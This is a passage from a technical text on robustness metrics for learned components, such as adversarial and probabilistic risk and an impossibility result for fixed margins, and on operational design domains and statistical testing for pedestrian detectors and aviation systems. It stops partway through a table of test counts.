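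A tester can avoid the collapse by grouping the images, as in the table, or by assigning a higher loss to a missed pedestrian than to a false alarm, so that the loss has more than two values. Zhai and colleagues instead propose choosing at random among several models for each input. In their example, five models are each 90% accurate, and no two of them fail on the same input. The worst tenth of inputs then has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for a single model of the same accuracy. Average accuracy is still 90%, so randomising spreads the errors over more inputs without reducing their overall number, which may be fairer to the people affected.

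### Changes to a single image

The measures so far concern which images a system receives. *Adversarial risk* concerns what could happen to each of them. A tester states a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, for instance every change that moves each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each image the tester takes the worst loss over that set, and then averages over images:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

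With a loss of 0 or 1, adversarial risk is the share of images that the model would get wrong under at least one allowed change. It takes the worst case over the allowed changes to each image, then averages over images. If every foggy image were vulnerable and no other image were, the adversarial risk would be 1%, because fog makes up 1% of use.

The inner maximum is also hard to find. In practice, testers run an attack, an algorithm that searches for a harmful change. A failed attack does not prove that no such change exists, though formal verification sometimes can. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) adds that training against the worst change usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images, and that for some classes of model no amount of data is enough to learn a robust one.

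They argue that a few rare changes cause most of this trouble, and propose to tolerate them. *Probabilistic robustness* replaces the worst change with a random one from a stated distribution $\mu$:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) puts the difference neatly: a test of adversarial robustness settles whether this probability is below one, while a test of average-case robustness measures the probability itself. (Strictly, a harmful change can exist and still have probability zero.)

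There are two common ways to combine the results for many images. One is to average $p(x)$. The other, which Robey and colleagues use, is to set a tolerance $\rho$ and count the images that fail on more than that share of changes:

$$R_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}(f(x+\delta)\ne y)>\rho\big]\Big]$$

The choice of tolerance can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that model C fails on 1% of the changes to each image, and that model D fails on every change to 1% of images and on no change to the rest. Both have an average $p(x)$ of 99%. At a tolerance of 0.5%, every image fails for C and 1% of images fail for D. At a tolerance of 2%, no images fail for C and 1% still fail for D.

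As Robey and colleagues note, the second formula is also an expected loss, with a new definition of what counts as an error. It still depends on the input distribution, and it also depends on $\mu$. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proposed a scale between random and worst-case changes, based on a norm with an adjustable exponent $q$. Setting $q=1$ gives the average loss over random changes, and larger values give more weight to the changes with the highest loss. Robey and colleagues object that it is hard to say what a particular $q$ means for a model's robustness, whereas a $\rho$ of 1% means that a model may fail on one random change in a hundred.

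*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure for networks that output a number rather than a class. It estimates a probable upper limit on the mean squared error under a given amount of noise. The measure treats the network as a black box, so a buyer could compute it without access to the model's internals.

### Adversarial training against training for random noise

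*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on random noise works best when the aim is robustness to random noise. It compared 229 models, covering 7 image datasets, 10 network architectures and 13 training methods. In adversarial training, an attack finds a harmful change to each training image and the model learns from the changed image. The methods aimed at probabilistic robustness include training with random noise and Robey and colleagues' method, which draws several random changes to each image and trains on the CVaR of the losses. A hybrid method uses attacks to search for large regions in which every change causes an error.

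The table gives results in per cent for one network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack is Carlini and Wagner's, and the noise is uniform, with a maximum change per pixel of 0.03 or 0.12. PRBench measures robustness to noise using only the images that the model classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns show that figure multiplied by the accuracy, to give the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both with and without noise.

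| Training | Accuracy | Under attack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 68.3 | 88.7 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 86.4 | 47.4 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 49.2 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 83.5 | 79.5 |

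Adversarial training beats both noise training and CVaR training on PRBench's own measure, even though those two methods are designed for random noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and they cautiously propose a "bold hypothesis" that separate methods for it may have little practical use.

The last two columns support this for strong noise but not for weak noise. At 0.03, the model trained on random noise gets 93.3% of all images right and the adversarially trained model gets 83.5%, because the adversarially trained model already makes far more mistakes without noise. It moves ahead somewhere between 0.08 and 0.10. Zhang and colleagues leave out images that a model gets wrong from the start, with good reason, since a stable wrong answer is not robustness in any useful sense. They also say that Robey and colleagues'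 code wrongly included such images. But Robey and colleagues' formula covers all images and counts a wrong answer as a failure, which suits a buyer who wants to know how often the system will be right.

Adversarial training is also slower than training with random noise. On this network, each pass through the training data takes about 30 seconds instead of 3, although CVaR training takes 61 and the hybrid 160. The adversarially trained models also tend to lose more of their robustness when tested on new images instead of training images.

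The model in the CVaR row keeps an accuracy of 33.5% under a 20-step version of projected gradient descent (PGD), but Carlini and Wagner's attack reduces it to zero. A tester who had run only PGD would have greatly underestimated the adversarial risk.

### Noise that nobody has measured

Uniform noise is convenient to simulate, but a real camera's noise may be stronger in dark areas, and vibration blurs neighbouring pixels together. A high score under uniform noise may say little about either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, observe that earlier work assumes a known noise distribution, which testers rarely have. They instead consider a set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible distributions and take the least favourable:

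$$p_{\min}(x)=\inf_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

With pixel changes of up to 16/255 (about 0.06), a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scores between 95% and 97% under three standard kinds of noise. It scores 76.3% under a distribution that an optimiser has fitted to cause errors, and zero under a strong suite of attacks. Wang and colleagues prove that the scores for noise, the fitted distribution and attacks must come in this order. They also prove that if $\mathcal{M}$ contains every distribution, the minimum equals adversarial robustness, because one of those distributions always produces the single worst change. The tester must therefore still state which distributions are possible.

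The method is meant to be conservative, but 76.3% is not a guaranteed minimum. The optimiser searches only mixtures of a few bell-shaped distributions, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't find the worst of those. In one comparison, the score is 84.2% under fitted noise that adapts to each image and 73.3% under fitted noise that doesn't. Noise that can adapt should be at least as harmful as noise that cannot, so a complete search would have found adaptive noise that lowered the score to 73.3% or below. A tester can still use such a figure as evidence that standard noise is too mild.

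Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, do derive a lower limit, for noise from a known bell-shaped distribution. They state it in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the terms cancel to leave something simpler:

$$p(x)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]}{\ell_{\min}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss a wrong answer can have, so errors cannot be frequent when the average loss is well below $\ell_{\min}$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $\ell_{\min}$ is at least 0.69, so an average loss of 0.07 under noise ensures that the model is right at least about 90% of the time. To raise this lower bound, the method trains on adversarial examples but gives the most extreme ones less weight. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report that the method consistently improves probabilistic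 robustness, and that the weighting can also help ordinary adversarial training. The bound applies only to the stated noise, so it doesn't solve the problem that Wang and colleagues raise.

### Why a fixed margin cannot hold everywhere

These measures all average over inputs, so a cautious buyer might also require that the detector's answer stay the same whenever an image changes by less than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that on a connected set of inputs, this requirement can be met only by a useless detector that gives every input the same answer.

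Hornischer defines a behaviour as something an observer can see a model do, such as answer "pedestrian". The model shows a behaviour robustly on an image $s$ if it shows it on $s$ and on every valid image $s'$ with $d(s,s')<\varepsilon$, where $d$ measures the distance between images. The behaviour is robust overall if the model shows it robustly on every image where it shows it at all. If the set of valid images is path-connected, meaning that any valid image can change gradually into any other without passing through an invalid one, then a behaviour that is robust overall is trivial, in the sense that the model shows it on every valid image or on none.

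The proof is short. Suppose that the detector answers "pedestrian" on an image $s$ and not on an image $t$. Because the set is connected, a continuous path of valid images leads from $s$ to $t$, and one can pick images along it that are each less than $\varepsilon$ from the next:

$$s=s_0,\;s_1,\;\dots,\;s_N=t,\qquad d(s_i,s_{i+1})<\varepsilon$$

1. The detector answers "pedestrian" on $s_0$.
2. The behaviour is robust, so the detector gives the same answer on every valid image within $\varepsilon$ of $s_0$, including $s_1$.
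3. The same reasoning leads from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and so on to $s_N$.
4. The detector therefore answers "pedestrian" on $t$, which contradicts the assumption.

The result holds however small $\varepsilon$ is, since a smaller $\varepsilon$ only makes the chain longer. It also holds for any distance or other notion of similarity that links all inputs by a chain, so it would apply to a language model's prompts if small rewordings could lead from any prompt to any other. The theorem concerns only whether answers stay the same, not whether they are right.

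Hornischer derives this as a special case of a more general result, which doesn't assume connected inputs or any particular definition of robustness. It starts from four principles:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it.
- Trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a model does not always show a trustworthy behaviour, there is some input on which it robustly does not show it.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it by a small change.

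Together these imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different answers. The argument adapts Fitch's paradox, a puzzle about whether all truths can be known.

### Ways out, and their price

The theorem doesn't apply if the valid images fall into separate clusters at least $\varepsilon$ apart. A detector can then give one answer throughout one cluster and a different answer throughout another. Hornischer accepts that some tasks are like this, but many are not. A handwritten 1 can gradually turn into a 7, and some real handwriting lies in between.

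Another way to avoid the theorem is to let the margin depend on the image, so that every image has some margin, however small. This condition is too easy to satisfy. Most neural networks compute a continuous score, and if a detector answers "pedestrian" whenever its score exceeds 0.9, every image with that answer has some small neighbourhood in which the score stays above 0.9. Hornischer points out that any such classifier counts as robust, even a badly trained one. Requiring a minimum margin would prevent this, but it would also bring back the fixed $\varepsilon$, and the theorem would apply again.

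Hornischer finds a probabilistic definition more promising. Under this definition, an answer is robust if it stays the same under random changes with a probability above some threshold, say 70%. Hornischer gives a two-state example in which a behaviour is robust in this sense without being trivial.

The probabilistic definition is less demanding, but a detector that robustly gives each of two answers on some images still cannot be robust on every image. Suppose that the same kind of noise affects every image and that any valid image can be gradually changed into any other through valid images. As the image changes, the probability that its noisy versions get the answer "pedestrian" changes gradually too. If that probability is above 70% at one end of the path and below 30% at the other, it must be 50% at some image in between, where neither answer is robust.

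### Requirements near a decision boundary

A car approaching a pedestrian records something close to Hornischer's chain. The pedestrian grows from a single pixel to hundreds, and a useful detector has to change its output at some point, even though the frames just before and after the change can be almost identical. No useful detector can meet a specification that forbids every such change, so the specification has to allow the change and limit where it may happen.

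One method is for the specification to leave a gap between the images that require different answers. It could require "pedestrian" for every clearly visible figure at least 40 pixels tall, "no pedestrian" for every empty street, and nothing for images in between. The gap must be at least as wide as the margin. The specification needs a minimum contrast as well as a minimum size, because fog can gradually fade even a tall figure into the background. The 40-pixel limit then becomes a safety decision, since it sets the distance within which the detector must respond to a pedestrian.

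Allowing "unsure" as a third answer also helps. The specification then forbids only direct changes between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" within the margin. A detector can meet this requirement on connected inputs if the band of unsure images is wide enough. A wider margin requires a wider band, and the car needs a safe response to every image in that band.

The author can also keep the strict margin but require it only for a share of images, for example 95% in each weather condition. This brings back an average within each condition. Hornischer's theorem does not establish how common fragile answers are, so the tester has to measure that.

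## Specifying the operating conditions

A requirement for a pedestrian detector needs limits, such as a minimum pedestrian height in pixels, a minimum contrast and a list of weather conditions. Engineers record these limits in an *operational design domain* (ODD), the documented set of operating conditions for which they designed a system. The limits they choose before testing can determine which of two systems performs better.

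Suppose that a carmaker removes fog from the ODD of the two detectors compared earlier. The other three conditions then make up all permitted use, in the same proportions as before:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, fog included | 1.77% | 2.22% |
| Error in the worst condition, fog included | 40% | 5% |
| Mean error, fog excluded | 1.38% | 2.19% |
| Error in the worst condition, fog excluded | 3% | 3% |

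A carmaker that requires an error rate of at most 5% in every condition, and then picks the detector with the lower mean error rate, therefore switches from B to A, although neither detector has changed.

The cars will still encounter fog. A carmaker who chooses A must ensure that the car recognises fog and either stops or hands over to a driver in time. Per million images, A makes 4,000 errors in fog and B makes 500. If the car recognises a share $r$ of the foggy images, A's errors in fog fall to $4{,}000(1-r)$, which is fewer than B's only if the car recognises more than 87.5% of foggy images. This assumes that A's error rate is the same in the fog the car misses as in the fog it recognises.

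### From cars to aircraft

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from driving automation. The engineering association SAE International, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, time of day, geography and the presence or absence of things like lane markings. The first edition used the term "driving mode", which SAE later dropped as too imprecise. A feature has only one ODD, which can contain many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them meet their criteria at once.

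SAE's levels of automation run from 0 to 5 and describe how a person and a system divide the driving. Level 5 has no operational design domain (ODD) limits, but at Levels 1 to 4 the level is a poor guide to a system's capability without the ODD. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago because physical barriers keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

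ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a hierarchy of attributes and a format for describing an operational design domain (ODD). It drew on a British specification from 2020, which BSI has since replaced with a practical guide to the ISO standard, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025). ASAM (2025), a standards association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025 to make ODDs readable by software. Engineers write rules in a text file or spreadsheet to include or exclude conditions, and can describe a vehicle's current conditions in the same terms.

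Aviation engineers separate the operating conditions of the whole aircraft from those of the learned component inside it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, calls the conditions of the whole product its *operational domain*. Engineers allocate parts of this domain to each subsystem, to each component that contains machine learning, and finally to the trained model. Each of these parts is an operational design domain (ODD). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also distinguishes the operational domain from the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues developed their terms for a joint aviation standard, which was scheduled for June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

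The term "operational domain" can mislead people who read about both aircraft and cars. For aircraft, it means roughly what "ODD" means for cars. But ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD uses it for the real world as it is, which will usually differ from the ODD. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes many misunderstandings to ambiguous definitions and proposes formal ones.

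### From the aircraft to the model

Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component that an aircraft uses during take-off. Its ODD has two attributes, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound):

$$0\le\text{Mach}\le 0.4,\qquad -1{,}300\text{ ft}\le\text{altitude}\le 15{,}000\text{ ft}$$

The engineers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model there, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. An aircraft taking off at −500 feet is then inside the component's ODD but outside the model's. The component has to keep this input from the model and switch to another function, such as conventional software.

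The two ranges form a rectangle, but not every point in it can occur. At Mach 0 and 15,000 feet, an aircraft would be standing on a runway at that altitude, and no such runway exists. The engineers cut off this corner, which leaves a pentagon.

The ODD can also be too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The limit is right if the designers meant to exclude such aircraft, but if they overlooked them, the component will encounter speeds of up to Mach 0.5 in service and the ODD will need correcting.

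Altitude and speed describe how the aircraft is operated. Kaakai and colleagues also list attributes of the environment, such as temperature, dust or the brightness of a camera image, and attributes of the system's health. An operational design domain (ODD) that covers only weather doesn't specify whether the component must still work with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

### A collision-avoidance system

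Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, specify the conditions for PYCASX, an experimental program that warns pilots of aircraft on a collision course. Existing designs look up the right manoeuvre in tables too large for ordinary aircraft computers, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One network gives vertical advice and another gives horizontal advice. Some of the conditions are:

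| Attribute | Whole system | Vertical network |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | Type C, free routes | Type C, free routes |
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Difference between the aircraft: up to 10,000 ft either way |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | Up to 5,000 ft/min either way | Up to 5,000 ft/min either way |
| Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | Not listed |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Not listed | 0 to 60 seconds |
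| Vertical speed the pilot's aircraft can reach | At least 2,000 ft/min | At least 2,000 ft/min |
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Not listed |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | Not listed | None |

To choose attributes for the whole system, Werner and colleagues divided the airspace into layers, from fixed structures to moving aircraft, and consulted the standards for existing collision-avoidance systems. They then considered whether each attribute affects the network's task. Absolute altitude doesn't affect a vertical conflict, so they replaced it with the difference in altitude. They also drew a diagram of the things involved in an encounter and their properties, which led them to add the pilot's reaction time as an attribute.

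Some ranges can be calculated from others. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet a minute, their altitude difference changes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each get 20 nautical miles closer in the same time. This is about 122,000 feet, the upper limit on distance in the horizontal network's ODD.

Other values are simplifications. Werner and colleagues set the reaction time to zero, in line with earlier research, and the GPS error to zero because only uncommon causes, such as solar storms, produce large errors at high altitude. But no pilot reacts in zero seconds, and according to PYCASX's description, pilots must check that a manoeuvre is safe before they start it. If the zero reaction time is read literally, the ODD excludes every real flight. A pilot who starts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute five seconds late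 ends up about 170 feet lower than one who reacts at once.

Each row of the full specification is also marked "include" or "exclude". In their 2025 preprint, Werner and colleagues explain that including a value permits it in combination with every other included value. They assume that any attribute missing from the list does not affect the system, which engineers must check later.

The format cannot make one range depend on another. If flight rules restrict the permitted speeds, the table can only give the widest range that any rule allows. It therefore permits combinations that no aeroplane can fly, such as an airspeed of 0 knots at 66,000 feet. These are harmless, but for the same reason the table can also permit unintended combinations that do occur.

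A specification for a learned component also needs to state how often different operating conditions occur, and EASA requires a distribution for each attribute. Werner and colleagues give a distribution only for attributes with a single fixed value, and leave the others blank until someone has collected the data.

The ODD determines which data to collect. Engineers use its ranges to check that the dataset has examples from every region of the ODD, and they simulate encounters that are too rare or dangerous to record. Deciding how many examples each region needs requires statistics. Werner and colleagues add a column for the sensor that supplies each attribute, which helps engineers trace errors in the data. Some attributes have no sensor of their own. The weather, for example, may be recorded only in the pixels of a photograph, so someone has to label the training images with it.

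Finally, the specification has to define what happens when the system leaves its ODD. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 3 feature alerts a person to take over, early enough for them to respond. A Level 4 feature must be able to bring the car to a safe state by itself, for instance if the motorway ends while the passenger is asleep. Both responses need a clear boundary, so ASAM wants every attribute value to be either inside or outside the ODD. "Fog" has to be defined measurably, such as by visibility below a stated number of metres.

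Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for the horizontal network with one that another consortium, MLEAP, wrote for the same task. MLEAP's has six attributes, and theirs has nearly three times as many. MLEAP's omits the type of aircraft, so its dataset could include helicopters. It also omits how fast the pilot's aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice. These objections are sensible, but Werner and colleagues validated their method against EASA's objectives for documentation and did not test whether a network built from the longer list gives better advice.

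### Inside every range and still unfamiliar

An input can lie within every listed range and still not belong in the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues call such data *novelty* and illustrate it with the take-off component. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number on a warm day. Suppose that engineers trained the model on flights in cooler air. In the example, an aircraft that should get the response for Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet gets the response for Mach 0.225 instead. Both points are well inside the ODD, so a range check finds nothing wrong. (The figures exaggerate the effect, since temperature alone would have to rise by 78% on the absolute scale to cause such a gap.)

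Once somebody notices the problem, engineers can fix it by adding air temperature to the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty before then, because engineers who knew which feature to measure would already have listed it. An error in data processing can be just as hard to detect. For example, a scaling mistake could turn an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000, which is an ordinary take-off altitude. A second, independent sensor could reveal that mistake but not a missing attribute.

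Engineers could keep adding attributes to the description of a camera's operating conditions indefinitely. Ten attributes with four values each already give more than a million combinations, and each combination covers countless different images. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, and a description like "clear day, city street" does not fix the exact value of any of them.

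In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid describe a fundamental mismatch: people specify operating conditions in terms that matter to people, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers. In their example, the object detector YOLOv5 labelled a painted building as a bus. A street with such a building could meet every condition in an operational design domain (ODD) for city driving. Conversely, fog and rain are hard for people but not necessarily as hard for a network.

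They argue that engineers who rely too much on a human description will become falsely confident, and that more detailed conditions and more training data will "at best" close a few more gaps. They propose that engineers also examine the trained model to find the conditions in which it works, and compare these with the written ODD. Where the two differ, the engineers could add a safeguard elsewhere in the system, and retrain the model only if the gap is dangerous and they have no better remedy.

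This is a position paper, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the idea is. Engineers would have to translate the model's internal workings into conditions that are useful for a safety analysis, and each round of retraining could change the result. Such an examination also could not replace the written ODD, because a carmaker still has to tell drivers in words where they may use the system.

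### Drawing the boundary from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the boundary of an ODD from recorded operating states. Each state is a list of numbers, such as an altitude difference and two vertical speeds. Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded state $x_i$, with a height of 1 at the centre:

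$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\Big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of the bump along each attribute. Bumps are wider where recorded states lie close together and narrower around isolated ones. The method then combines them:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If a new state has a value of 0.6 on each of two bumps and practically 0 on the rest, its combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The state belongs to the ODD if this value reaches a threshold. The method sets the threshold using held-back recordings, so that future states from the same source have at most a chosen probability, such as 10%, of falling outside the ODD. If engineers know of states that don't belong in the ODD, the method shrinks the bumps that contribute most at those states until the combined value there is low.

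Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two collision-avoidance networks, using about 622,000 recorded states for the vertical network and 386,000 for the horizontal one. They knew each network's true domain, so they checked the derived ODD against it at a million points. More than 99% of the points that the derived ODD accepted were in the true domain. But at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the points in the true domain for the vertical network and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings do not cover large parts of the domain. Half of the points were spread evenly over slightly widened ranges, so these percentages are not shares of flight time.

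An alternative is to use the convex hull, the smallest region without holes or dents that contains all the recorded states. It can include combinations that never occur. When Christensen and colleagues removed part of the vertical domain, 55% of the points they tested in the missing part still fell inside the hull. With the bumps, 4% were accepted, and 0.6% once the method had examples of states to exclude. The bump method can therefore represent dependencies between attributes that a table of separate ranges cannot.

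The main limitation is that the boundary is based on the conditions in the data, whether or not the system works in them. If a carmaker derived an ODD for detector A from ordinary driving records, the ODD would include fog, despite A's 40% error rate there. It would also exclude safe conditions that were not recorded. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also did not test how wrongly labelled states, or a distribution shift between development and use, affect the method.

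The method also doesn't find missing attributes. If nobody recorded air temperature, the take-off state from the warm day still lies among familiar values of altitude and Mach number. The collision-avoidance networks are a favourable case because their inputs are nearly the same quantities engineers use to describe an encounter. Engineers could try to place bumps around whole images, but each image would have millions of dimensions. With sparse data in only five dimensions, the result already depended heavily on the width of the bumps. At a fixed threshold, the overlap between the derived and true regions (intersection divided by union) was at most 3% with the default width and as much as 59% with a narrower one.

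### Adding frequencies

Christensen and colleagues merge repeated recordings of the same state, so how often a condition occurs does not affect their boundary. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) instead includes frequency in the ODD. It starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things in the environment and their properties. The ontology divides all situations into classes, and the engineer gives each class a probability.

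Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany there are about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy in use there is

$$\tfrac{3}{7}\times 85\%+\tfrac{4}{7}\times 95\%\approx 90.7\%$$

Both testers can get this figure without taking new photographs by weighting their results for cats and dogs in the same way. They need some test images of each class, and they must recalculate the uncertainty because a class with few images may now count for more.

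The probabilities are hard to find because there are so many of them. Ten attributes with four values each would need more than a million, one for each combination. Wiesbrock asks the engineer only for the frequency of each value on its own, 40 numbers in this case, and for simple functions that describe how attributes depend on one another, such as temperature on season. An algorithm then works out probabilities for the combinations. The functions matter because the separate frequencies don't determine how often values occur together. If there is fog during 1% of use and darkness during 30%, the two could occur together during anywhere from 0 to 1% of use.

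Wiesbrock applies this to automatic train operation. The model builds a railway line from segments, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and makes tight curves rare on high-speed lines. It positions each signal by its distance along the track, its distance to the side and its height above the track. The example shows that an engineer can write down such a model for a complicated environment. It does not show that the model's probabilities match a real railway, which Wiesbrock suggests checking against observed statistics.

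A specification that states how often each named condition occurs still needs to limit the expected loss within each one. Wiesbrock describes a system that may miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average miss rate is almost exactly at the limit, even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore applies the limit to each group separately and uses the probabilities only to weight situations within a group.

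Engineers also need to know when to stop dividing the classes. Wiesbrock proposes dividing them until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, but acknowledges that this is hardly possible to do systematically. For example, the class "city street, clear day" includes a few images, such as those of the painted building, that are much harder than the rest, and no attribute distinguishes them.

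Random sampling from real use can partly compensate for an incomplete list of attributes, because it also picks up painted buildings that nobody listed. But labelled photographs are expensive, and Wiesbrock recommends combining random sampling with simulation. A simulator that builds scenes from the listed attributes produces a painted building only if someone thought to list one. Simulated tests can therefore have the right mix of weather and still miss the inputs that worry Ryan and McDermid.

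### An assumption to check

An ODD records the conditions in which a system's makers intend it to operate, and SAE states that its taxonomy implies no judgement about how well a system performs. A manufacturer may set the limits for commercial reasons, such as expected revenue. The breadth of an ODD therefore doesn't prove that a system works inside it or fails outside it. ISO 34503 likewise doesn't cover test procedures or the monitoring of ODD attributes.

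The claim that detector B is robust within its ODD depends on two facts that the ODD itself does not establish. The detector must meet the 5% limit in each listed condition, which only tests or proofs can show, and the cars must stay within those conditions or respond properly when they leave them. For example, changing "fog" to "heavy fog" in the ODD would not improve the detector.

The list of attributes may also be incomplete. ASAM accepts that no ODD can cover everything that may occur in the real world, and treats an ODD as complete only relative to a chosen list of attributes. An engineer can confirm that the ODD specifies every listed attribute, but cannot confirm in the same way that the list contains every attribute that matters. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to find some omissions only in tests or in service, and then to revise the ODD.

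Each revision changes how much of the specified range the existing tests cover. If the airline's records show cargo aircraft taking off at Mach 0.45, the engineers can quickly raise the limit from 0.4 to 0.5. But the earlier tests stop at 0.4, so the engineers have no evidence yet for the added speeds.

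## Testing a system condition by condition

Engineers need test results for every condition in an ODD, including any they add later. The number of tests each condition needs depends mainly on how low its permitted failure rate is. Finding test cases can be harder than running them, because some conditions are rare in ordinary use.

### The ISO procedure

Under ISO's draft on statistical methods, developers first describe the domain of use, then list the *perturbations*, which are the changes in input or surroundings that the network should withstand. They specify the range and intensity of each. They can derive the list by breaking the domain down into weather, light and road conditions, or by working back from failures in the field to kinds of change that nobody had listed. For a pedestrian detector, they would get fog and low sun from the domain, and might add a scratched lens cover from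 field records.

Next, the developers set a threshold for each property they will test and write down their reasons. If they cannot set a threshold at the outset, they set it during development, from a baseline measurement. Testers then measure the network in each part of the domain against the threshold for that part. Where possible, they first test each perturbation separately to see which one causes a failure. They then test meaningful combinations, such as rain on a dirty lens, which can reveal failures that no single perturbation causes. The draft lets the organisation decide which combinations are meaningful.

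ISO describes several pass criteria. A tester can compare performance with and without a perturbation and set a maximum allowed drop. For a known perturbation, the tester can instead set a maximum share of failed tests. For example, the tester can swap neighbouring letters in a sentence and count how often a classifier changes its answer, which requires no labels because the test only compares two outputs. A tester can also estimate the probability that a random perturbation causes a violation and compare it with a critical probability chosen beforehand. ISO recommends some other measures, such as estimates of the smallest harmful change, only for comparing models.

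### A drop or a floor

Suppose fog reduces one model's accuracy from 50% to 49% and another's from 95% to 85%. Only the first model meets a specification that allows a drop of at most 5 points, and only the second meets one that requires at least 80% accuracy in fog. A buyer who needs a working detector should therefore specify a minimum accuracy. Adding a limit on the drop is also useful, because a large drop suggests that slightly thicker fog might push accuracy below the minimum.

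A small drop in accuracy is also hard to measure. If the tester uses 1,000 clear images and 1,000 unrelated foggy ones, a measured drop from 50% to 49% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the true drop could be zero or 5 points. ISO also describes *minimal pairs*, two inputs that differ only in the perturbation. If fog turns 10 right answers wrong among 1,000 such pairs, and no wrong answers right, the measured drop is still 1 point but the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points. But testers usually have to make such pairs by adding artificial fog to clear photographs, so the result may not hold for real fog.

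### Counting tests without a failure

To support a floor, a tester can run $n$ independent tests in one condition and accept the system only if it passes them all. A system with failure probability $p$ passes all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the specification limits failures to $p_0$, the tester wants a system at or above that limit to pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p_0)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}\approx\frac{3}{p_0}$$

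For a limit of 5%, this gives 59 tests. The airport-sign system described earlier had a target of 0.0002 missed signs per taxi operation, which requires about 15,000 approaches, or about 34,500 at 99.9% confidence. Hoeffding's bound required 380 million because it covers every possible failure rate, while this calculation relies on the rate being small.

A tester can also allow a few failures in a longer test:

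| Limit on the failure rate | Tests with no failure | Tests with at most one | Tests with at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
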